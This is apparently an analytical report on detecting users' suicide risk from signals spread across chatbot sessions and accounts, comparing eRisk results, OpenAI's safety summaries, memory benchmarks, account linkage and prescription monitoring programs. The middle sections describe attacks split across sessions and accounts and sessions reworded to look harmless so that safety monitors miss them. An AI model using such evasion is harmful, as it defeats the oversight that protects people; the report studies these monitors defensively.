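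The length of a user's history may still carry some real information about distress. In eRisk, a yearly research contest, programs read the histories of Reddit users one discussion thread at a time and decide when to raise an alarm for depression. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the depressed users in that year's collection had taken part in an average of 398 threads, against 296 for the comparison group. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026), which used the same collection for training, found that depressed users typically wrote about 2.6 times as much text at every stage. A detector that learned to treat volume as a sign of depression would do well in this contest but would raise false alarms for lonely or chatty people who are not depressed.

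### When the same people are flagged again and again

The worked example assumes that false flags fall at random across users, but they are likely to fall repeatedly on the same people. A novelist might write about a character's suicide for months, a nurse might ask about overdoses at work, and a widower might return to his wife's death every evening. The classifier repeats its original mistake in each new session, so the later flags add little new evidence.

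The three-flag rule becomes much less precise if false flags are concentrated among even a few users. Suppose 1% of ordinary users are flagged on 20% of their sessions, as people at risk are, and the rest are flagged less often, so that the overall average is still 2%. The rule then produces about 3,900 false alarms instead of 860, and its precision falls from 27% to about 8%. A company that knew only its average flag rate could not predict this drop.

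Chiu's entry to eRisk raised an alarm only after three consecutive rounds of high confidence, to avoid reacting to a single emotional post. If errors were independent, this should have removed most of the false alarms. On a validation set of 179 users, 20 of them depressed, the requirement reduced false alarms from 17 to 16. In a version that also read other people's posts in each thread, false alarms rose from 15 to 16. These results offer little support for Chiu's claim that the rule reduces spurious alerts. One reason the rule had so little effect is that each round's score was based on an average of all the posts so far, so three consecutive scores relied largely on the same evidence.

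Nine users without depression set off alarms in every version of the system. They wrote with empathy about depression, often about other people's experiences or their own past episodes, and the classifier scored them above 97%. Three depressed users never scored above 30% in hundreds of rounds, and no rule for combining the scores could have found them.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) measured how risk factors in chatbot replies, such as claiming emotions or encouraging attachment, cluster within conversations. It examined 6,237 replies from 705 conversations, taken from a study of chats linked to delusions. Once a risk factor had appeared in a reply, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely to appear in the next reply as in an average one.

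In the worked example, after one session is flagged, the same person's next session is only 1.08 times as likely as average to be flagged. In the version with the novelists and nurses, the figure is about 1.9, which is enough to bring precision down to 8%. The Microsoft figures are much higher but not directly comparable, because neighbouring replies have more in common than separate sessions do, and because the study measured what chatbots wrote, not whether users were in danger. Some of the conversations were presumably riskier than others throughout, which would produce clustering even if Bayes' rule applied perfectly. The result is still a good reason to count each session only once, however many of its messages are flagged. Akpinar and colleagues warn against using such detections to judge individual users.

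A company can check its rule against real cases instead of assuming that flags are independent. Reviewers could examine a random sample of accounts with three flags, and the share they confirmed would replace the figure from the formula. The company could also compare each person's flags with their own usual rate, so that a novelist who is flagged steadily would not set off an alarm. But this method would also treat steady flags from someone who had been suicidal for months as normal.

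New kinds of information probably help more than further readings of the same kind. On the official eRisk test, Chiu's system had a precision of 0.71 when it read only the user's own posts and 0.80 when it also read the surrounding discussion, with almost no loss of recall. When Chiu kept only the posts that most resembled symptoms of depression, the system's error score, which also penalises late alarms, roughly doubled. The filter made the empathetic writers look more depressed and removed the quieter posts that showed some depressed people's distress. Tools such as OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry forward notes on serious concerns only, could have the same problem.

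### Precision in real records

The best-scoring system in eRisk 2025 found 94% of the depressed users with a precision of 77%, usually after only eight threads. In 2026, according to Chiu, the best entries from ten teams had precisions between 73% and 95%. These results are impressive, but 11% of the users in the 2025 collection were depressed. Parapar and colleagues also list several entries that flagged almost every user and so had a precision of 11%, the base rate.

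The 2025 winner's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the comparison users, which makes its likelihood ratio about 26. At the worked example's base rate of 0.1%, a system with the same error rates would find 940 of the 1,000 people at risk but raise about 35,000 false alarms, so its precision would be under 3%. Depression shows up over years of posts, whereas a suicidal crisis may last for days.

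Hospitals have tried to predict suicide and self-harm by combining much richer records. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. Precision, the share of flagged people who had the predicted outcome, was 6% for suicide, 16% to 17% for self-harm treated in hospital, and 9% for a combined outcome of self-harm or suicide. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, the models missed more than half of those who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

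The average likelihood ratios in that review ran from 6.5 to 9.9, so a model that combined diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier admissions was about as informative as a single flag in the worked example. The three-flag rule's likelihood ratio of more than 370 looks very optimistic beside the results from either eRisk or hospitals. The gap shows how much less informative real signals can be, when combined, than the independent signals in the formula. The hospital comparison is a little unfair to chatbot companies, because the hospital models had to predict what patients would do over the following months, sometimes more than a year ahead, while a chatbot company could try to recognise distress that someone is expressing now.

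Spittal and colleagues also calculated the precision that a likelihood ratio of 10 would give in different groups. It would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population, where the base rate is 0.01% a year, 17% for suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in that same group. They concluded that the algorithms are not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and that hospitals should assess the needs of every patient who has self-harmed.

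Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. Five of the 167 models they found performed well on data from outside the original study. But researchers had tested only 8% of the models on such data, and every study that developed a model was at high risk of bias. Both groups criticise the quality of the research, and much of their disagreement comes from how they judge success. Spittal and colleagues ask whether most of the people labelled high-risk go on to self-harm or suicide. Seyedsalehi and colleagues ask whether a model ranks people in the right order and gives them accurate probabilities. A model can pass the second test and fail the first, because the people it correctly ranks highest may still have a probability of only 2%.

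For a chatbot company, this suggests using a combined score to decide which accounts reviewers read first, since a rough ranking is enough for that, but being much more cautious about treating it as a finding about a person. Even then, reviewers may stop paying attention if nearly every case is a false alarm. *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction* reports that alert fatigue already makes such tools hard for clinicians to use, and that the models with reasonable results were mostly built for narrow groups, such as military veterans or patients with chronic psychiatric conditions. A company could narrow its own search by counting flags only for users who had once mentioned suicide explicitly. This would probably improve precision a good deal, but it would miss Teresa, who never mentioned suicide explicitly.

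## How can a company connect warning signs across chats and accounts?

To combine evidence from several chats, a company must first decide what to keep from each one and whose record to add it to. Companies and researchers have published tests of three designs. In the first, a model writes short notes about serious concerns, and the chatbot can use them in later chats. The second keeps a small set of the most suspicious fragments from a long history. The third groups similar requests from different accounts and examines each group as a whole. OpenAI tested the notes on conversations that imitated people at risk, while researchers tested the other two on cyberattacks and other deliberate misuse. None of these tests measured whether the design helped real people in danger.

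### Notes carried from one chat to the next

OpenAI uses short factual notes, called safety summaries, to carry warning signs of suicide, self-harm and harm to others from one ChatGPT conversation to later ones. When a chat contains something that may matter for safety later, a model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes a note, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time. If a later chat raises a serious safety concern and the note is relevant, ChatGPT uses the note in responding. It may try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest a safer alternative.

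Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when the model should write a note, how much earlier context matters, and how long ChatGPT should keep considering it. OpenAI has not published the resulting rules, so outsiders don't know the threshold for writing a note or how long a note lasts.

Whether the notes help Teresa depends on how serious a chat must be before the model writes one. If the model writes a note only after a plainly serious chat, there will be no record of Wednesday's conversation about sleep, and the chat about the letter will look as harmless as before. The system would then miss much the same risks as a safeguard that checks each conversation separately. But if every run of bad nights leads to a note, OpenAI will hold sensitive notes on a great many people who are fine. The company writes that the earlier conversation may contain only "subtle signs", which suggests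 a fairly low threshold, but it also reserves the notes for "rare, high-risk situations".

A note has one clear advantage over a count of flags because it preserves what the person said. From a count, ChatGPT could learn that Teresa had one worrying chat last week. If a note recorded that she thinks her brother would be better off without her, ChatGPT could also see why a letter to him deserves care.

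OpenAI has since announced a related change. ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse if the user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes the announcement, a company post of 30 October in which OpenAI also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many of the referrals depended on signs from more than one chat.

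### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested the system on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, using conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. When the signs were spread across separate conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. OpenAI had also updated how ChatGPT handles risk that builds up within one long conversation. In those tests, the gain was 50% for conversations about suicide or self-harm, but only 16% for those about harming someone else.

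The announcement does not include the starting rates or specify whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If ChatGPT had responded safely in half of the suicide and self-harm cases before, a relative gain of 39% would raise that to about 70%, while a gain of 39 percentage points would raise it to 89%.

Since no rate can exceed 100%, the figures put an upper limit on the earlier performance. On the relative reading, ChatGPT gave the intended response in at most 72% of the suicide and self-harm cases and 66% of the harm-to-others cases before the change. On the other reading, the limits are 61% and 48%. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so these are not estimates of how ChatGPT performed in everyday use. But they imply that it was failing more than a quarter of the hard cases in which the signs were spread over several chats.

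OpenAI published no false positive rate. It checked whether the notes made ordinary conversations worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This is reassuring for most people, who will never have a note. A harder test would look at users who have an accurate note and then ask for something harmless. For example, someone who has recovered from a bad month may ask whether two cold remedies are safe together, and ChatGPT could treat the question as a sign of danger.

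OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that most notes contain a small error, or that about one note in six is badly wrong, if bad notes score 1 and good ones score 5. The second would be much more worrying, because a false statement about someone's suicidal thoughts would also affect their later chats. The announcement does not explain who or what assigned the scores.

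There are no published results on whether the notes led people to seek help or reduced harm. Constantin reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which might include such results.

Evaluators can study real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) used 20,000 to examine the safety of Ash, an AI therapist. In one check, a language model reads a transcript and judges whether it should have been flagged for suicide or self-harm risk. Its instructions include a warning that people who deny or play down their distress may still be in danger. Each judgment covers a single transcript, but OpenAI could adapt the method to pairs of chats. It could have the second chat judged with and without the note from the first, then compare the results to see what the note added.

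### Accurate notes can still mislead

Even a note that was correct when the model wrote it can cause problems later. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents' memory, includes several such problems in mental health support. In one example, a user with a record of anxiety has begun to sleep very little without feeling tired, and has bursts of rapid talk followed by a crash. A clinician would consider mania, but an assistant that treats the old label as settled may attribute all of this to anxiety. In another category, an assistant recalls reassuring the user before and plays down worsening symptoms.

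Memory can also make an assistant overreact to a minor, outdated or resolved issue, as *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes. The study attributes a failure to memory only if the assistant would have avoided it without the stored information. OpenAI could apply the same test to its notes.

Deleting notes after a fixed period would limit both kinds of error. The right period is hard to choose because a suicidal crisis may pass in days while depression can last for months.

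An assistant may also remember a crisis and do little about it. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, using simulated users based on the chat histories of 22 volunteers, who had donated a median of 364 sessions each. They varied each user's tone and knowledge of health to produce 1,584 personas. Each persona had 60 sessions with an assistant that could store facts and summaries between chats.

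In two thirds of the 14,256 simulations, the persona had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. In half of those, the persona never mentioned the crisis again, and in the other half, the persona brought it up one to three more times. The remaining simulations had no crisis and served as a comparison.

The assistant gave plainly unhelpful advice in only about 2% of sessions, but it more often omitted support that clinicians expected. After a suicidal crisis, it did so in 59% of the scored sessions where the persona did not return to the subject, compared with 31% where the persona did. For anxiety, the figures were 83% and 67%. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or to suggest a plan for next steps. Many people who hide their distress presumably wouldn't bring the subject up again, and that is when the assistant omitted support most often.

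The assistant also timed its advice worse after a crisis. About 7% of its advice then pushed users towards steps they were not ready for, compared with 2% in similar calm stretches of the same conversations. The problem was greatest when the persona's recovery had stalled.

Min and colleagues studied a situation closer to a vulnerable user's than any of the attack studies did, but they did not test the detection of scattered signs, because each crisis was explicit and took place in one session. Their assistant also used a general-purpose memory and ran on Gemma 4, a fairly small open model, so we can't judge from the results how well OpenAI's notes work. The results do suggest that a company needs to decide what its chatbot should do with a note, including whether the chatbot should raise the subject itself.

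### A small memory of telling fragments

A note-writing model has to decide at the time whether a remark will matter later. A company could instead keep the remarks themselves and compare them as more arrive. Azarafrooz (2026) tested this idea on attackers in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, using CSTM-Bench, a benchmark released in April 2026. It has two sets of 54 synthetic histories. In each set, 26 histories contain an attack spread over roughly 20 to 40 sessions and 28 are harmless. Half of the harmless ones include activity that resembles part of an attack.

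The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged every history in three ways:

- It read each session separately, and the history counted as an attack if any session looked like a violation.
- It read the whole log in order and gave one verdict.
- It read a small memory with room for 50 entries. As messages arrived, a ranking program scored them by how surprising they were, and the memory kept the highest-scoring ones.

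In the first set, every attack had at least one session that looked bad on its own. For the second set, another model reworded many of these sessions to look harmless individually, but kept the concrete details that connected them.

| What the model read | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, second set | False alarms, plain histories | False alarms, histories resembling attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
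| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The small memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Judging sessions separately produced the most false alarms, probably for the same reason that a one-flag rule does.

The poor result from reading the whole log is more surprising, because the log contained all the evidence. Recall with this method fell by almost half between the two sets, from 23 attacks to 13. Even the longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, so nothing was cut off and length alone does not explain the drop.

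Azarafrooz gives two explanations. One is that the model accepted the reworded sessions as routine work even when it could see them side by side. The other is dilution, meaning that a few odd sessions among many ordinary ones may look like the normal untidiness of someone's work. Six attacks in the second set illustrate dilution. The model flagged at least one session from each attack when it read that session alone, but cleared the full log that contained it.

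Reading the whole log still helped, revealing five of the 12 attacks that were invisible in every separate session. A company might do best to keep its per-conversation safeguard and add a check across sessions, since each finds cases that the other misses.

An earlier benchmark gives similar results for individual users. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) simulated users with 10 to 400 messages each about biology or computer security. The system kept the 30 messages with the highest risk scores for each user and passed them to a model, which classified the user as harmful or harmless. With Llama-3-70B as that model, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller model the researchers had trained specifically for safety checks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

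They also tried keeping each user's most recent messages. This worked when about half of a harmful user's messages were harmful, but it failed when harmful messages were rare, because ordinary ones pushed the older evidence out. In the same way, a few days of questions about job applications could push everything Teresa had written about her sleep out of a memory of recent messages. Choosing messages by their risk score avoids this, although a large number of harmless messages still raised the false positive rate of every classifier in the study.

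The figures from CSTM-Bench are too uncertain to show how much better the small memory is. With only 26 attacks in each set, the 95% confidence interval for the small memory's recall on the second set is about 54% to 86%, compared with about 32% to 68% for the whole log. Azarafrooz acknowledges that most of the differences are within the margin of error. The histories are also synthetic, all the judging and rewriting relied on Anthropic's models, and nobody tried to improve the first-draft prompts.

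It is also unclear why the small memory did better. The model received different instructions when it read the memory, which may explain some of the gain. No attack history had more than 40 messages, so a memory with 50 entries had room for all of them if each entry holds one message. In that case, the improvement may have come more from how the memory merged and ordered the messages than from what it discarded.

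Choosing the right fragments is probably harder for distress than for attacks. An attack tends to leave distinctive details, such as a file name that appears in two sessions, while a remark about being tired or not wanting to bother anyone is unlikely to rank high for surprise. A filter can also discard less obvious evidence, as happened in Chiu's eRisk entry. A memory that selected departures from a person's own habits might suit distress better, but neither benchmark tested one.

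### Clustering across accounts

Both of these memory designs need to know which messages belong to one user. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to do without that knowledge. Their monitor looks for attackers who divide a task among several accounts, and it groups requests by content, whoever sent them. It handles each new request in four steps:

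1. A standard monitor, which sees only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The system compares the embedding eₜ with the centre cⱼ of each existing cluster, using the dot product ⟨eₜ, cⱼ⟩, which is higher for more similar texts. If the best match reaches a set threshold, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
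4. Each cluster stores its most suspicious requests. If the new request has a high score, or if the cluster has gathered enough suspicious requests from other sessions, a language model reads the evidence from the different accounts together and decides whether to allow the new request.

In the fourth step, a cluster qualifies for review when its k highest scores add up to more than a threshold and at least k of its requests are individually suspicious. Several moderate signals can therefore trigger a review that none would have triggered alone.

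The monitor is fast because it compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres instead of with every earlier request. It rarely needs the slow final step, so about 99% of requests take hardly longer than with a standard monitor. Akpinar and colleagues also reduced computation when they monitored chatbot replies for psychological risk factors. They used a simple classifier to choose which replies a language model should examine, which cut calls to the language model by 97% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The computation required therefore need not prevent a company from looking across sessions.

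Brown and colleagues mixed the attacks into simulated traffic from coding and web assistants. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused a request. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks, with false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. The standard monitor caught 75%, with a false positive rate of 2.7%.

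With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, clustering caught 65.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.47%, while the standard monitor caught 55% at the same rate. At a more sensitive setting, clustering caught 85% of attacks with a false positive rate of 4.3%, compared with 9% for the standard monitor when it caught as many.

These false positive rates would be a serious problem for a large consumer chatbot. In the earlier example of a million users with ten sessions each, a 1.47% rate would mean wrongly refusing something in about 147,000 conversations. Fewer than one conversation in a hundred involves a person in danger, and clustering's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew.

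The researchers also had six people spend two months trying to defeat the monitor. In an early version, ambiguous examples stayed in the clusters for too long and caused many false alarms, a problem that applies to any system with a memory. The team dealt with this by removing duplicates and passing only the most suspicious examples to the final model.

### Why clustering may not find a distressed person

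According to Brown and colleagues, clustering helps when the fragments of an attack leave enough repeated, related evidence. It is reasonable to expect such evidence from attackers, because the pieces of a divided task share a goal and often a vocabulary. Teresa's chats have very little in common except that she wrote them. The monitor would separate them, grouping her CV with other people's CVs, her question about sleep with thousands of similar questions, and the letter to her brother with other family letters.

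Clusters about despair would have the opposite problem, because a cluster of messages about hopelessness might soon contain thousands of people with high scores and qualify for review almost at once. The final model would then be used to search for a common plan among people who have never met. Finding that many of them were unhappy would not identify which of them had shown other signs elsewhere.

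A more basic difference, according to Akpinar and colleagues, is that an attack has an adversary, a definite criterion for success and an identifiable point of failure, while psychological risk may develop gradually without any of these and depends on circumstances the monitor cannot see. This affects how researchers test a monitor as well as how they design it. They can mark the request that completes a cyberattack and check whether the monitor acted before it. Teresa's chats may contain no such moment, so researchers would first have to agree on when someone should have noticed the risk.

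Clustering could still help the company spot trends. If many young users began to ask about the same dangerous online challenge, their questions would probably form a cluster, and the company could improve ChatGPT's answers for all of them. To find one person whose warning signs are spread across several accounts, the company would have to group messages by person, which requires linkage.

### Recognising the same person

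Sessions in one account are already linked, although several people may share a login. Companies can link separate accounts by comparing details that people tend to carry from one account to another, but any of these details can be misleading.

| Detail | What suggests one person | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | One card pays for both accounts | A parent or employer may pay for several people, and free accounts may have no card |
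| Phone number | Both accounts used the same number for verification | Relatives may share a number, and phone companies reassign old ones |
| Device | The same phone or browser signs in to both | Couples, siblings and library visitors share devices |
| Network | Both accounts connect from the same internet address | Homes, schools and mobile networks put many people behind one address |

Bayes' rule applies to linking accounts as it does to estimating risk. Suppose Teresa has one other account among a million. The odds that any particular account is hers are about 1 to 1,000,000. Now suppose an account uses her home internet address, which she shares with three other people, each with an account. If two accounts of the same person share an address 60% of the time, and a random account has a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of sharing hers, the likelihood ratio is 200,000. The odds rise to 1 to 5, a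 probability of about 17%.

If the account also uses her laptop, the probability goes up again, but the laptop is limited evidence because people who live together often share computers. If 80% of people with two accounts use both on one device, and 20% of pairs of people in the same home share a device, the extra likelihood ratio is only 4. The probability that the account is Teresa's rises to 44%, so it is still slightly more likely to belong to someone she lives with. A shared phone number would be much stronger evidence. If it occurs in 50% of pairs of accounts that belong to one person, and in 2% of pairs that belong to two people who share a home and a laptop, it raises the probability to about 95%.

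These percentages are invented, but they show why a company can't treat matching details as independent. If it simply multiplied the evidence from the laptop and the network, it would be almost certain that a married couple was one person.

More comparisons also produce more false links. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a system that wrongly matched one pair in a billion would create 500 false links. Comparing the same accounts with a list of 1,000 banned users would take a billion comparisons and create about one false link. Searching for banned users is therefore much easier than finding any second accounts that vulnerable people might have. Even so, OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case.

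In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that monitors lose much of their advantage when a service cannot link the accounts involved. A company could link accounts on weaker evidence, but it would then merge the histories of unrelated people more often.

As with alarms, how much evidence a link needs depends on how the company plans to use it. A 44% probability that two accounts are related might justify showing the possible link to a reviewer if one account already has a serious flag. It would not justify permanently combining their histories or contacting a relative about what the other account contains. Uncertain links are also easier to undo if the company keeps them separate from the record.

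Users can help correct some of these mistakes, but only if they know about them. According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, people can appeal by email or through customer support, and the company reverses its action if the appeal succeeds. Someone who loses an account because of a mistaken link will notice and can appeal. But if a chatbot becomes more guarded because of a note about the user's husband, the user may never find out why. OpenAI's announcement of the safety summaries mentions no way for users to read or correct them.

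## What has prescription monitoring achieved by joining records across doctors and pharmacies?

New York began monitoring prescriptions for drugs such as morphine and heroin in 1918 and stopped three years later, according to Joshi, Jent and colleagues in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program* (2025). By 2021, every US state had a working prescription drug monitoring program, or PDMP. Most of these programs are now part of the response to addiction and overdoses involving opioids, the family of painkillers that includes morphine and oxycodone.

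Prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs) are useful to compare with chatbot monitoring because researchers have measured what happened to patients afterwards, including how many died. The Australian state of Victoria launched one of the best-documented programs, SafeScript, in April 2019. According to Deloitte's *SafeScript Review Final Report* (2024), pharmaceutical overdoses killed 372 people there in 2016, more than the 291 who died on the roads.

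### How a PDMP joins the records

When a Victorian doctor issues a prescription for a monitored medicine, or a pharmacy dispenses it, SafeScript automatically receives a copy. The Victorian Department of Health says clinicians don't have to enter anything, because the copy comes through existing electronic prescription services. Using those services also meant the developers didn't have to build separate connections to more than 20 clinical software systems, according to *SafeScript*, an article from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners.

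The system adds the record to the patient's history and compares that history with thresholds. The next time a doctor or pharmacist is about to prescribe or dispense a monitored medicine to that patient, a coloured notification appears in their usual software, and they can open the history with one click. *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation on Rates and Characteristics* (Picco, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes what triggers a red notification. *Doctors being referred to AHPRA for not checking prescription history*, a guide from the regional health body North Western Melbourne PHN, covers amber and green.

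| Notification | What triggers it | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No monitored medicine in the last six months, or only from the same prescriber and with no red alert | Nothing |
| Amber | More than one provider in six months, an average daily dose equivalent to 50–100 mg of morphine, or dispensing from four or more pharmacies | Open the history and review it |
| Red | Four or more prescribers, a dose equivalent to more than 100 mg of morphine, or a risky combination of drugs, all within 90 days | Open the history and review it |

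Suppose a man gets oxycodone from four different doctors, on 3 March, 20 March, 14 April and 20 May. The May prescription turns his SafeScript record red. It stays red until early June, when the 3 March prescription is more than 90 days old. SafeScript can also show a red notification for dangerous treatment by a single doctor, such as an opioid taken together with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative.

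Matching a prescription record to the right patient is the same task as linking chatbot accounts, but pharmacies have better details, such as a name, a date of birth and a home address. The United States has no national patient number, though, so a PDMP there may still have to decide whether Liz Moreno of Elm Street is the Elizabeth Moreno who lived on Oak Avenue last year. A missed match could keep both halves of her history below the threshold, and a false match could lead a doctor to refuse a patient because of someone else's prescriptions.

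US state prescription databases also used to have little or no integration with one another, according to *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017). Buchmueller and Carey found that when a state required doctors to check its database, its residents became more likely to get opioids from prescribers in other states. Most states now exchange records through shared hubs such as PMP InterConnect, but what a doctor can see still depends on which states have agreed to share.

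Many American PDMPs also show doctors a commercial risk score. The best known, Bamboo Health's NarxCare, converts a patient's history into three-digit scores for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, plus an overdose risk score. The scores are based on factors such as the number of prescribers and pharmacies, the doses, and the overlap between prescriptions. A score can combine several weak signals into a number that a doctor can read in seconds.

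Bamboo Health does not publish the full formula for its scores, so a doctor cannot work out exactly why a patient scored 600 and not 300. Someone with cancer and several specialists may score highly for reasons unrelated to misuse. In 2021 the magazine Wired described a woman whose score had apparently risen because the database listed her dogs' medicines under her name. The studies of prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) laws do not isolate the effect of these scores, so it is unclear from them whether a score helps doctors more than the prescription history alone.

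### Fewer patients with many prescribers

Picco and colleagues examined 6.8 million prescriptions for monitored medicines, which 562 Victorian general practices wrote for about 810,000 adults between 2017 and mid-2023. For each month, they calculated how many patients per 1,000 had received prescriptions from four or more prescribers in the previous 90 days. They did the same for drugs that SafeScript did not monitor at the time, such as antidepressants and antipsychotics. SafeScript probably did not cause any change that affected both groups of drugs.

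Use of SafeScript was voluntary for the first year. At the launch, the rate for monitored medicines fell by 3.55 people per 1,000 relative to the comparison drugs (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 5.08). This left the rate 15.4% below what the researchers would have expected without the program, and it kept falling for the rest of that year. After checks became compulsory in April 2020, there was no further sudden drop, and the trend turned upwards.

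Before the launch, the gap between monitored and unmonitored drugs had been widening by 0.14 people per 1,000 each month. If the later estimates are changes in that slope, as is usual in this type of analysis, the gap narrowed by about 0.15 a month in the voluntary year, then widened slowly, by about 0.06 a month, once checks were compulsory. At that pace, it would take about five years to undo the initial drop. Picco and colleagues describe "a sustained decline in the longer term", which fits the first year better than the three that followed.

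The compulsory phase is hard to judge because so much else changed at the same time. It began as COVID-19 restrictions took hold, and these affected which doctors were available and how patients saw them. Australian Pharmacist also notes that Australia tightened its prescribing rules in June 2020, with smaller packs and limits on repeat prescriptions. Many clinicians willing to use SafeScript may have already started, and others may have tired of the notifications.

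Some doctors didn't check the joined records. Australian Pharmacist's *Lack of SafeScript use linked to patient's death* describes a coroner's inquiry into the death of Bradley Liefvoort, whose doctors had collectively prescribed more opioids and other drugs than he medically needed. The coroner found that nine general practitioners had failed to check SafeScript on 71 occasions in six months. SafeScript already held the combined records that could have alerted them, and checking it had been compulsory for more than a year when he died.

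The Victorian Department of Health's *Response to recommendations from The Department of Health* (2023) proposed new enforcement powers for SafeScript, the prescription monitoring system, which by then was collecting 46,000 records a day and had 36,600 registered users. In its *Response to Recommendations from Department of Health* (2026), the department agreed to remind clinicians that they must check SafeScript itself and not depend on the alerts in their own software.

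Picco and colleagues also compared the 4,258 patients who had multiple prescribers only before the launch with the 14,216 who had them afterwards, including those who had them both before and after. People with a recorded substance use disorder were somewhat more likely to be in the group that had stopped, and people with chronic pain were less likely. Patients aged 85 and over had the highest odds of any age group of having stopped. Some of them had probably died or moved into residential care, so this result is weak evidence that the program changed their treatment.

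### Four doctors at one clinic

In the Victorian study, 96% of the multiple prescriber episodes involved doctors at only one clinic. Most of these patients may just have seen whoever was free, rather than travelling between practices and hiding each visit from the next doctor, as the phrase "doctor shopping" suggests. Picco and colleagues note that most Australian general practitioners work in practices with at least six doctors, and only about 2% work alone.

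The true share of episodes confined to one clinic could be lower than 96%. The data came from about 55% of the practices in three regions and left out visits to other practices and to specialists outside general practice. The researchers could identify prescribers only within each clinic, and their article does not explain how they followed patients from one clinic to another. They must have done so in some cases, since 4% of the episodes involved more than one clinic. But if a patient who visited two clinics sometimes appeared in the data as two people, the study would have missed the kind of episode that a PDMP is designed to find.

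NSW Health's *Evidence behind notifications and alerts* explains that the system in neighbouring New South Wales counts all prescribers at a practice as one, because patients often see more than one of them. A patient gets a red alert for multiple prescribers only after prescriptions from four different practices. If the figure of 96% is even roughly right, this rule would flag almost none of the episodes in the Victorian study.

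There is a reasonable case for both thresholds. Doctors at one clinic usually share a patient's notes, so they learn less from a PDMP, and an alert wastes time if the patient saw another doctor only because their usual one was on holiday. But Picco and colleagues point to evidence that care from three or more general practitioners can lead to missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescribing even within one clinic. They could not tell which episodes were clinically appropriate, so the study does not estimate either rule's precision in identifying patients in danger.

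### What American mandates changed

Buchmueller and Carey studied prescriptions covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Between 2007 and 2013, ten states began to require doctors to check the prescription drug monitoring programme (PDMP) in at least some circumstances. Relative to other states, the share of patients with five or more opioid prescribers fell by 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by over 15%. The share who made four or more new-patient visits within six months also fell by 15%, which suggests that fewer people were searching for a willing doctor. The laws had no effect on prescriptions for antidepressants or statins, so better coordination of care in general probably doesn't explain these declines.

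Prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs) had no effect when checking them was voluntary, apparently because most doctors didn't check them. A year after Florida's program opened, fewer than one in ten of the state's physicians had created a login. When New York made checks compulsory in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

In Victoria, by contrast, the clearest improvement came while use was voluntary. The software's design is probably a large part of the reason. Victorian doctors saw a coloured notification in the program they already used, whereas many American doctors had to remember to log in to a separate website. Victorian clinicians presumably also knew that checks would soon be compulsory. Picco and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on clinical care in the voluntary year gave people time to adopt the system.

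The best evidence that shared records can change treatment comes from a randomised trial described in the review *Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain*. The trial included 754 American patients who had each filled opioid prescriptions from at least three prescribers at three or more pharmacies within three months. For a randomly chosen group of these patients, prescribers received the patient's prescription records and a letter about safer practice. Over a year, this group had greater reductions than the other patients in the number of prescribers (by about 24%), pharmacies (16%) and opioid prescriptions (15%). The trial did not measure overdoses.

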